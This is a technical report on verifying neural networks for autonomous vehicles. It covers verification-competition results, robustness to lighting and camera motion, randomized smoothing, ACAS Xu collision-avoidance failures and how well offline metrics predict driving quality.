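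α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the instances, but this doesn't mean that it could settle 94% of the questions a car developer might ask. The proposers choose the networks, the disturbances and the time limits, and some of them remove instances that are too easy. The team behind α,β-CROWN itself proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. Errors are also still common: eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, although most of the penalties went to a single new tool with a bug in the way it wrote out counterexamples.

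The extended track included an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 34 and Vibecheck refuted 17, a total of 51, so at least one instance has both a proof and a counterexample. Neither tool lost points, probably because of the new tolerance rule for counterexamples that narrowly miss a violation.

### The benchmarks closest to driving

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks related to driving or moving cameras, and on two others that help explain those results.

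| Benchmark | Network and image size | What can vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | Every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLO | Small object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | Every pixel | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB | Detector with about 100,000 parameters | Two unknowns | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million parameters, 32 × 56 pixels | Every pixel, within limits derived from a camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
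| cGAN | 0.5–68 million parameters, 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels | Five unknowns | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters, 224 × 224 pixels | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | About 70,000 parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | Every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The three traffic-sign networks sort photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. They are binarised, so most of their weights and intermediate values can only be −1 or +1, which saves memory and power in a car. The best of them classifies 96.45% of the German test images correctly. For each network, the designers picked three images and five radii, from 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel, which gives 45 instances in total. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that no tool in the 2022 competition could handle these networks. In 2026 three tools found counterexamples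 for 36 instances, but none produced a proof. The networks do change their answers under small disturbances in those 36 instances, so better verifiers could not prove them robust. The other nine remain open. Binarised neurons are hard to verify because their output jumps from −1 to +1, and straight-line bounds do not fit a jump as tightly as they fit the bend in a ReLU.

YOLO is a family of object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image. For the competition, the designers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and trained it on adversarial examples. This version takes images 52 pixels wide, while the original normally takes images 416 pixels wide, with 64 times as many pixels.

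Four tools settled all 39 instances of the CCTSDB benchmark, which is named after a Chinese collection of traffic-sign photographs. Each instance has only two unknowns, which may be the horizontal and vertical position of a patch on the image. In *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, Luo, Ma and Han (2023) proposed patches as a more realistic disturbance for object detectors and complained that verification had hardly any benchmarks for driving.

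MetaRoom concerns indoor robots, but the disturbance it studies, camera movement, matters just as much on a road. The permitted movements are about 0.00001 metres along one axis, or 0.00025 degrees around another. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves about 0.67 metres between frames of a camera recording 30 frames per second, which is about 67,000 times the permitted distance.

Networks with few sensor inputs are easier to verify. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the verifier Marabou to a network that parks a simulated Audi. Its inputs are 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals from each of the last five time steps. The team took one moment from each of three parking manoeuvres and checked whether the network could give a dangerous command there, such as strong acceleration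 with a sharp left turn. Marabou ruled out all six dangerous commands they defined. But these queries covered only the three recorded inputs, not regions around them, so running the network three times would have given the same information. For noisy inputs, the team used Marabou to check 1,000 random samples per test, and in one test 11% of them led to a dangerous command. Bellotti and colleagues leave verifying ranges of inputs to future work, although a network of this kind seems a good candidate for it.

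### Why the number of parameters misleads

VGG16 has about a hundred times as many parameters as the traffic-sign networks, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The vision transformer has about 70,000 parameters, and 77 of its 200 properties remained unsettled. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the designers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so this benchmark can hardly expose a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere.)

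The VGG16 properties range from a change in a single pixel to a change in all 150,528 colour values of the input. If one pixel changes, it affects at most nine of the roughly 50,000 sums that each filter computes in the first layer. Its influence spreads in later layers, but most ReLUs stay either active or inactive, and a verifier has to split only the unstable ones. If every pixel changes, every sum in the first layer varies, and many more ReLUs can become unstable unless the radius is tiny. Each bound takes more computation in a network with more parameters, but the number of cases depends more on how many inputs vary, how far they vary, and which activation functions the network uses.

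Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures of ten kinds of object. With a radius of 2/255, one network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.04%. A wider network classified 85.37% correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 60.28%, and 14.33% of the queries timed out after 1,000 seconds each. With a radius of 8/255, accuracy fell to about 57%, which is too low for a driving network to be useful, and the share of images with proofs fell to about 35%.

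The networks in current driving stacks are much further from what verifiers can handle. PilotNet, a steering network from 2016, would still be small enough to verify judging by its 250,000 parameters, but its input has 39,600 values, about five times as many as the reduced YOLO's. UniAD, a more recent research system, processes six camera images at once, each 1,600 by 900 pixels in the nuScenes dataset on which its developers tested it. Its input therefore has about 26 million values, more than 170 times as many as VGG16's. UniAD is also built largely from transformers, and those in the competition have only two or three layers. Their designers shrank them and replaced one type of normalisation to make verification easier, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest input in the competition, from an aerospace benchmark, has 1.2 million values.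 The tools refuted all six properties in that benchmark, but a refutation needs only one bad input, so this doesn't show that proofs are possible at that size.

### From pixels to weather and camera angles

Letting each pixel vary independently within a range simplifies the mathematics but poorly describes real disturbances to camera images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, describe driver-assistance networks as highly sensitive to noise and changes in lighting. Noise may alter each pixel separately, but a change in lighting affects many pixels together, which a verifier can exploit.

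Suppose the whole picture becomes brighter or darker by the same amount *b*:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b, with −β ≤ b ≤ β.

The image may have millions of pixels, but *b* is the only unknown. A verifier can treat this formula as an extra layer in front of the network and compute bounds over the range of *b*. For example, suppose the property to verify is w ≤ 2 for the small network w = x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which outputs 1 at the recorded input (1, 1). If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.5, the property is false, because w reaches 2.5 at (1.5, 0.5). But this counterexample makes one pixel brighter and the other darker. If both change by the same *b*, x₁ − x₂ stays at 0 and w = 1 + b, so w never exceeds 1.5 and the property holds for every brightness change of up to 0.5.

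Having few unknowns also makes it practical to split the input range. A verifier can cut the range of *b* into a thousand pieces and verify each one separately, whereas halving the range of each of the reduced YOLO's 8,112 input values would produce 2^8112 pieces.

Fog needs more information about the scene. A common model is

x′ᵢ = tᵢxᵢ + (1 − tᵢ)A, with tᵢ = exp(−κdᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance to the object at pixel *i*, κ the density of the fog and A its brightness. Distant objects fade more than near ones. If the distances are known, there are only two unknowns, κ and A. Rotating a picture about its centre has one unknown, the angle, but each new pixel value is a weighted average of old ones, and the weights change with the angle. The value therefore follows a curve with kinks, which the verifier has to enclose between straight lines over a short range of angles. Moving the camera is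 harder still, because near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. The MetaRoom team therefore calculated its images from a dense three-dimensional map of the room.

However, the competition version of MetaRoom loses most of the advantage. Its designers calculated each pixel's lowest and highest values during the camera movement and gave the verifiers the resulting box. This replaced one unknown movement with 5,376 independent pixel values, so the box includes countless images that no camera position could produce. A proof for the box also covers the movement, but the box grows quickly with the distance moved, which may be one reason the permitted movements are so small.

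Other designers train a second network to generate the disturbed images. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator produces pictures of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools have to prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. As with the fog formula, the proof covers only the images that the model can produce, which may not include those that occur on the road. The formula leaves out the halos around headlights in real fog, and a generator may never produce a muddy lorry at dusk. However, a proof for brightness can cover a change of 50 shades, far outside any pixel box for which a verifier is likely to succeed.

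### Boxes around objects

An object detector must draw a box in the right place around each object as well as label it correctly. Engineers usually measure how well two boxes agree by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A natural property to prove is that the IoU of the predicted box and the correct one stays above a threshold for every permitted disturbance.

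*VerifIoU* (2024) does this for a network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft. The method uses interval propagation to get a range for each coordinate of the predicted box, then turns these ranges into a lower bound on the IoU. The second step is difficult because the IoU rises as an edge of the box approaches its correct position and falls once the edge passes it.

Take two boxes of height 1 at the same level. The correct box runs from 0 to 10. The left edge of the predicted box lies somewhere between −1 and 1, and its right edge between 9 and 11. One way to bound the IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in turn:

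- The overlap lies between 9 − 1 = 8 and 10 − 0 = 10.
- The predicted area lies between 9 − 1 = 8 and 11 + 1 = 12.
- The union is the sum of both areas minus the overlap, so it lies between 10 + 8 − 10 = 8 and 10 + 12 − 8 = 14.
- The IoU lies between 8/14 ≈ 0.57 and 10/8 = 1.25.

The upper limit is impossible, and the lower one is too low, because the calculation combines a small overlap with a large predicted box, which is the dependency problem again. Bounding the IoU formula as a whole avoids this. The IoU only gets worse as an edge moves away from its correct position in either direction, so the minimum occurs where both edges are at the ends of their ranges. The four combinations give 0.80, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.83, so the exact lower limit is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7, only the second method verifies the prediction. *VerifIoU* reports an overall benefit from this method on its industrial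 runway case.

The runway network predicts a single box, while a road scene needs many. The reduced YOLO divides its image into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 845 in all. Detectors of this kind then run non-maximum suppression, which deletes boxes that overlap a more confident one. *VerifIoU* leaves this step to future work, and the competition avoids it by stating its property on the network's raw output. The property requires that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence. Proving it rules out a missed object but not a false detection, and a car that brakes hard for a false detection can also cause a collision. It is also unclear what threshold to require. *VerifIoU* raises the question of at what distance from the runway the detection should become stable, and a car developer would have to answer the same question for pedestrians.

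### Certificates from random samples

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for networks of any size because it doesn't analyse their layers at all. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to it many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose f would return the winning label for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with p above ½. If someone then changes the image by a distance *r*, this share can fall no lower than

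Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share stays above ½, and the label of g therefore stays the same, as long as

r < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nobody can run f on every possible noisy copy, so *p* must be estimated from a sample. If σ = 0.25 and f returns the same label for all 100,000 sampled copies, then *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.95.

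A radius of 0.95 limits the combined change across all the pixel values in an image, which range from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that allows a change of 2.7 brightness levels per value on the reduced YOLO's input, but only about an eighth of a level on a 1,600-by-900 colour image. The method runs easily on large networks, but the change it can guarantee against at every pixel shrinks as images get bigger. The MetaRoom team has also applied smoothing to camera movements, adding noise to the camera's position instead of the pixels.

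Unlike a deterministic proof, the guarantee applies to g rather than the original network, so the car would have to run g, using many noisy copies of the image for each decision. There is also a small chance that the guarantee is false because the sample was unlucky. At 99.9% confidence per image, about one in 1,000 certificates may be false. 99.9% confidence in a certificate doesn't mean that the car recognises 99.9% of signs.

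The verifiers NNV and n2v also include a statistical method, based on conformal prediction, with a weaker guarantee. It uses random inputs from the permitted set to calculate a range that will contain the outputs of most further random inputs. Smoothing covers every image within the radius, provided the estimate of *p* is right, whereas the conformal method allows for rare exceptions inside the set, which an attacker or a careful tester would look for. The competition results for SobolBox, a tool based on sampling and optimisation, show how such exceptions can matter. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its search comes nowhere near a violation. It settled all 60 instances of one benchmark correctly, but two of its 21 answers on cGAN were wrong.

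### The space between certificates

Suppose a developer has verified the lane-keeping network on 1,000 recorded images, allowing each pixel to change by up to two brightness levels. As the car drives, pixels usually change by far more than that between frames wherever an edge has moved, so the regions around even two consecutive frames of the same recording don't overlap.

The gaps are hard to fill with more certificates. If each certificate covers movements of up to 0.00001 metres in either direction, as in MetaRoom, one metre of forward travel would require 50,000 certificates, for a single scene and lighting condition with no sideways movement. All of them would have to succeed, but six of the 100 MetaRoom properties are false.

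The table can still support a statistical estimate. If the developer chose the images at random from the conditions the car will meet, and 660 out of 1,000 have certificates, then the network is probably robust around at least 60% of new images from the same conditions. But, like an estimate from ordinary tests, it doesn't identify which new images those are. For example, a proof about a photograph of a stop sign taken from 20 metres doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign taken from 19 metres.

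## Why does a verified network not make a safe vehicle?

Suppose verifiers improve until a developer can certify the lane-keeping network around every one of a million recorded images, so that no permitted change to any of them moves the steering angle by more than δ. To conclude that the car is safe, the developer would also have to assume that:

- the steering angle for each recorded image is right,
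- every image the camera takes on the road lies in a certified region,
- steering errors of up to δ never add up to a lane departure, and
- the rest of the driving stack, the vehicle and the other road users behave as expected.

Local robustness implies none of these, and each can be false while all the certificates are true.

### A stable answer can be wrong

Local robustness doesn't require the original steering angle to be right. If the angle is wrong, a robustness certificate guarantees that a little noise won't correct it.

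Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, faced this problem when they verified small steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA. At each camera position, they calculated how far fog, darkness or low sun could move the steering away from the network's own angle for the clear image, which may be wrong. They checked the steering in clear weather separately, by driving. They point out that a clear-weather certificate would be worthless because the deviation is then zero by definition, even for a network that drives straight off the road.

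A developer could instead require the output to stay close to the correct steering angle. Someone would then have to supply that angle for every image, and the angle a human driver chose is only one of many that would have kept the car in its lane.

### Steering errors change what the camera sees

Certified regions are tiny compared with the change from one camera frame to the next. Certification is also difficult because the network's steering affects the images it receives later. A developer can record many kinds of weather in advance, but the views from a car that has drifted half a metre to the left and points slightly towards the verge occur only if the network steers it there. Retraining the network changes its errors, and therefore which images need certificates.

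An error at one position may also make the next error more likely. A network might steer slightly left when the car is centred in its lane and slightly further left when the car is off-centre. Each output can be within δ of the angle for some recorded image while the car moves steadily towards the edge of its lane.

### How far a small steering error carries a car

Ghalan and colleagues calculated how large a steering error their simulated car could tolerate. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. When the car is centred, it has 0.668 metres of space on each side. It drives at *v* = 8.94 metres per second (32 km/h), and the distance between its axles is *L* = 3.005 metres.

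They use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and ignores tyre slip. If the front wheels point an angle δ away from straight ahead, the car's heading changes at a rate of (v/L) tan δ. For small angles tan δ ≈ δ, so a constant steering error Δδ produces a heading error after *t* seconds of

Δψ(t) = (v/L) Δδ t.

The car then moves sideways at v sin Δψ ≈ vΔψ. Adding up this sideways speed over *T* seconds gives the offset

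y(T) = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

To find the largest tolerable error, set the offset equal to the available room and solve for Δδ. With *T* = 1.85 seconds,

Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians ≈ 0.84 degrees.

The two degrees allowed in the earlier lane-keeping example would therefore be too much even at this low speed, since the car would drift 1.6 metres. Now suppose that a developer has proved a tighter limit of 0.5 degrees. Whether this is enough depends on the speed:

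| Speed | Tolerable steering error | Drift in 1.85 s with an error of 0.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 8.94 m/s (32 km/h) | 0.84 degrees | 0.40 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.17 degrees | 2.0 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.075 degrees | 4.5 m |

The network's certificate is good enough in a 30 km/h zone, but only up to about 42 km/h. On a motorway, the car could cross more than a whole lane while the network still satisfied the same certificate.

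The calculation assumes that the error and the speed stay constant for the whole 1.85 seconds, and that the car starts in the centre of the lane and parallel to it. The small-angle approximation barely affects the result, because at the tolerable error the heading is never more than five degrees off. The assumption that the car starts in the centre matters more, because on the simulated arterial road one of the networks let the car stray up to 0.42 metres from the centre even in clear weather. That leaves a margin of only 0.25 metres and reduces the tolerable error to about 0.3 degrees.

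The most uncertain number is *T*, the time an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to simulated highway laps, using the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane, and then used the same value for the arterial road. It may differ at 30 metres per second. If the car corrected itself in half the time, the tolerance would be four times as large. Because *T* depends on how the network and the car behave together, analysing the network alone cannot determine it.

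The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If an error of 0.84 degrees changed sign at every control step, five times a second, the car would drift only about 7 centimetres, instead of 67 when the sign stays the same. A certificate limits the size of each error, but the errors can still all point the same way. This is realistic because fog or a low sun affects consecutive images similarly.

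Ghalan and colleagues compared the tolerance with the average deviation over the whole road. Brief errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so it can hide a large error on a single bend. For a network trained only in clear weather, the average deviation on the arterial road was 69% of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 37% in low sun, yet the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. They attribute these failures to weaker versions of the disturbances, for which the calculated deviation does exceed the tolerance. But the car failed at full strength, so this can't be the whole explanation. A local error hidden by the average, or images taken when the car was already off-centre, would fit the failed laps better.

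### Parts that the proof leaves out

In a modular driving stack, a verified detector may locate a cyclist correctly every time while the prediction module wrongly predicts that she will wait behind a parked van. Faults can also arise in the ordinary software around the network. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists data, preprocessing, other software components, output controls and deployment workflows as sources of failure, and quotes a practitioner who found that failures are "rarely isolated to the model".

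The proof also does not cover timing, so a certificate for one image guarantees an answer but not when it arrives. If the answer arrives 0.2 seconds after the camera takes the picture, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has moved four metres and steers for a position it has already left.

Many requirements concern a whole sequence of images. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated rainy night in which another vehicle partly blocks the view. The perception system's confidence rises at first, then falls, and is negligible at 25.55 metres, the distance the car needs to stop. If the system detects the obstacle later than that, the car can't stop in time. A verifier could in principle still prove local robustness for every image in such a sequence, because the network can keep reporting no obstacle when each image is changed slightly.

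Verifying a network also leaves out other road users. Even if a car perceives and steers perfectly, a driver from the next lane may cut in too close for it to brake in time. Verifying an end-to-end network doesn't cover delay or traffic either. Guan and colleagues add that researchers have benchmarked end-to-end driving networks far more than they have formally verified them, and that most public papers on these networks report better scores instead of guarantees.

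### The ACAS Xu networks

The clearest example of verified properties that do not add up to a safe system comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. The original design reads the advisory from a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. The system switches between them according to the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, note that ten properties of these networks became a popular benchmark for open-loop verification. These were the results of the first attempt to prove them, in 2017:

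| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when a much slower intruder is far away | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated choice in the same situation | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
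| No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | 42 | Proved for all |
| Strong turn away from a nearby intruder (two properties, one for each side) | 1 each | Both proved |
| "Clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away (two properties) | 1 each | Both proved |
| No strong turn when the aircraft are well separated in altitude | 1 | No answer |
| After a weak left turn, with the same separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

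None of these properties requires the aircraft to stay apart. In the property about an approaching intruder, for instance, the two aircraft are about 460 to 550 metres apart and closing at 590 metres per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn of three degrees per second moves an aircraft only about seven metres sideways. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance below 152 metres (500 feet) at the same altitude. A network can therefore satisfy the property in every such encounter without preventing any of these near collisions.

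Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. They assumed perfect sensors, exact and immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They worked backwards in time from every possible near collision, looking for a path that began outside the system's 18.5-kilometre range. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They usually found an unsafe path within a minute, and the near collisions still happened when they replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding.

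The failures have different causes. In one encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. A longer range might solve this, so the failure is partly a design flaw. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In a third, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. A local robustness proof for inputs near one end doesn't cover inputs near the other, so it would not have ruled out the jump, which Bak and Tran suspect caused the failure.

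They proved safety when the system's own aircraft flew at 305 to 366 metres per second, but only for the version that rounds its inputs. At 294 metres per second, they again found a near collision with the original networks. Random simulation would have made the system look safer. In a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, an average of only about 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 138 metres per second in these unsafe cases, while the backward analysis had found an unsafe case at 269.

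Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, by contrast, proved all ten of their closed-loop scenarios safe. The proofs don't rule out the near collisions, because each scenario fixes the speeds and lets the starting position vary only within a limited area. The networks are also an early prototype, so the near collisions don't show that an ACAS Xu in service would fail. But they do show that the system was unsafe even though dozens of statements about its networks were true.

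### Safe vehicles with fragile networks

Conversely, a network can fail a robustness test while the vehicle stays safe. Suppose one bad image makes the steering jump by five degrees for one frame, a thirtieth of a second. At 8.94 metres per second, the car's heading changes by about half a degree, and the car drifts sideways at 8 centimetres per second until the network corrects it. The effect is even smaller in a real car because the steering takes time to move. Similarly, a tracker can keep a pedestrian in its list of objects when the detector misses her in one frame.

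Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its single worst frame, which rejected networks that drove without trouble. Even under their later criterion, one network failed certification on the arterial road in fog and at night, although the car stayed within 0.59 metres of the centre in fog and 0.30 metres at night. These failures were justified, because the property allowed a different strength of fog or darkness at each of 133 camera positions, and some combinations that no ordinary drive would meet do push the average deviation about 20% beyond the tolerance.

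Some errors are irrelevant to the car's task. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) studies an emergency braking system that must keep at least two metres from any obstacle. The pictures its image classifier got wrong included one of a car too far away to be a hazard and one of a car slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough for the system to violate that requirement. A robustness test counts each as one error.

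Engineers can also design the rest of the vehicle to cope with the network's errors. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modelled missed detections and measurement noise as random disturbances and showed that an adaptive cruise control system remains stable despite them. Stability doesn't rule out a collision, because a vehicle with a stable controller can still come too close to the one ahead before it settles. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that corrects estimates of distance and lane position, whose errors can grow in rain and fog, so that the vehicle stays within a set of safe states. Neither approach requires a robust network, but both depend on a realistic description of its errors. For example, a tracker that bridges one missed frame won't help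 if fog hides a pedestrian for three seconds.

### Starting from the vehicle's requirements

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, conclude from problems of this kind that the specification should begin with the whole system. Their main argument is that people can't write down what a perception network should do. A formal definition of every image that contains a pedestrian would be very hard to produce, and perhaps impossible. The requirement for an emergency braking system, however, fits on one line:

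at all times: vehicle is moving ⇒ distance(vehicle, object) > Δ.

They also argue that some misclassifications matter more than others, so an adversarial example means little until someone works out its effect on the system. Developers who test robustness should compare images of similar scenes as well as images with similar pixel values. Moving a cyclist half a metre to the left changes thousands of pixel values but should hardly change the detector's output.

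In an experiment by Dreossi and colleagues, a network's accuracy did not show whether a car would hit an obstacle, or at what speed. The network had to detect a cow on the road and trigger the brakes of a simulated car. After the team retrained it on images it had misclassified, it reached an accuracy of about 92% on validation images. The car still hit the cow when it was in the most difficult positions, but at a lower speed because the car began to brake earlier.

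Seshia and colleagues concede that system-level requirements alone are not enough. Large systems are too complex to verify in one piece, so engineers have to reason about the parts and need requirements for them. The constraints the team derived from the braking requirement showed where to search for bad images but did not amount to a specification of the network.

Even someone who accepts the whole case against relying on component proofs can use them to rule out particular faults. A developer might prove that, on a set of images from a stretch of road, no brightness change within a stated range moves the steering by more than 0.05 degrees. If the car then leaves its lane there, the engineers can rule out sensitivity to such changes on those images and look for another cause. A failed proof can be just as informative. When verification showed that an ACAS Xu property about weak left turns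 was false, it also produced an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate, and the network's developers planned to retrain it.

Proving a property of a network can establish that the vehicle is safe, provided the property is derived from the vehicle's motion. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) agree that open-loop analysis alone can't justify safety, because it ignores the feedback. For adaptive cruise control, they first prove that a car never hits the one ahead if it always chooses its acceleration from a permitted range, which depends on the gap and the relative speed. They then use a verifier to check whether the network always stays within that range. If it does, the car is safe for a journey of any length.

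*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) checked the same kind of property and found a bad controller. A successful proof would have guaranteed that two cars on a simulated highway never crash. Instead, the verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of inputs for which the network violated the property, including situations in which braking would have prevented a crash. The network had learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, and such training rarely includes the worst cases. Its inputs describe the cars' positions and speeds, so this approach still assumes that the car measures them correctly.

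## How well do offline results predict driving?

To find out whether an offline test predicts driving, researchers measure the errors of many networks on recorded images, let each network drive, and compare the results. They usually report a correlation coefficient. Its size ranges from 0, when offline error has no straight-line relationship with driving quality, to 1, when the relationship is an exact straight line. The coefficient is often negative because lower errors should go with better driving, but only its size matters here. Its square is the share of the variation in driving quality that offline error accounts for, which is 16% for a correlation of 0.4 and 64% for 0.8.

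### The first comparisons

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained and evaluated 45 steering networks for the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. A rule-based expert handled the throttle and brake. Each network attempted 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data. The team compared the share of completed trips with the mean squared steering error on a recorded expert drive. Among the half of the networks with the lower errors, the correlation was only 0.39. Restricting the networks this way tends to reduce the correlation because the errors vary less, but a developer choosing between several good networks faces the same narrow range.

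Changing the test images improved the correlation more than changing the formula. Adding images from two cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77. These images resemble the view from a car pointing the wrong way, so they test whether the network can recover. With the front camera alone, the highest correlation was 0.65, from the quantised classification error, which sorts each steering command into left, straight or right and counts the mismatches. The thresholded relative error, which counts the images where the error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's angle, reached 0.64. Adding up errors over successive images did not improve the correlation, which surprised the team because the sum should reveal a steady drift.

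Two of the networks had similar offline errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affects an average over hours of driving.

Ul Haq and colleagues (2019) compared offline and online test verdicts on individual scenarios instead of ranking networks. The verdicts on two steering networks differed in 44% and 34% of 50 simulated scenarios. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to three networks and 90 scenarios. A network failed the offline test if its average steering error reached 2.5 degrees, and failed the online test if the car strayed about a metre from the centre of its lane. The verdicts differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios.

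Across the three networks, failing an offline test was strong evidence of a bad drive, but passing one barely changed the odds. Of the 270 simulated drives, 224 (83%) failed. The failure rate was still 77% (150 of 194) among cases that had passed offline. Of the 76 cases that had failed offline, 74 also failed in the simulated drive, and the other two were close to the limit on short roads. The team also looked for road and weather conditions in which offline testing would be enough, but no rule they found predicted agreement between offline and driving results with more than 71% accuracy.

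Part of the disagreement may come from the 2.5-degree limit. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it to match a drift of one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which is correct if the car's heading is 2.5 degrees off. But if the front wheels stay 2.5 degrees off, the heading error keeps growing, and the bicycle model gives a drift of about 3.7 metres. A limit of about 0.7 degrees would match the one-metre drift, and more cases would have failed it. The team reports that many disagreements remain with a limit of 1.25 degrees.

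Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the first of these studies but found high agreement. They objected that the "correct" steering angles came from an autopilot that had followed a different path and so received different images, and that averaging over a whole scenario hides errors just before a failure. They therefore examined only the images shortly before the car failed, matched each to the most similar training image, and used that image's steering angle as the correct one. Measured this way, offline errors were large before most failures, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car, and there were few false alarms.

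The two findings are compatible. Stocco and colleagues used images from the network's own driving and selected them after they knew where the car had failed. Their method can help explain a failure, but a developer who has only a recording of a human driver doesn't know which images to select, and the recording may not contain them.

### Eighty-two variants on harder routes

The 2018 networks controlled only the steering, on simple routes. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with networks that also control speed, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They made 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that combines camera images with lidar, by changing the part that processes images, removing the lidar, stopping the training early, or randomly switching off 10 to 30% of the network's units during the drive.

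Their main measure of driving quality is CARLA's driving score,

DS = (1/*N*) Σ RᵢPᵢ,

where *N* is the number of routes, Rᵢ the share of route *i* that the car completes, and Pᵢ a penalty factor for collisions, red-light violations and other infractions. A car that covers 95% of a route without an infraction scores 0.95 for it, whereas a count of completed trips would record a plain failure.

The quantised classification error and the thresholded relative error, the two best formulas for a front camera in 2018, had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. The distance between the end of the planned path and the end of the expert's path, a common measure today, had a higher correlation of about 0.61. The 0.22 may be low partly because Aich and colleagues set the boundary between "straight" and "turning" at 0.5, apparently half of full steering, so most ordinary bends would count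 as straight.

They propose a metric that gives more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same image, with different units switched off at random, and compute the variance uᵢ of its outputs. The uncertainty-weighted error is

UWE = Σₜ βₜ × mean over images of (uᵢ^γ × Lₜ,ᵢ),

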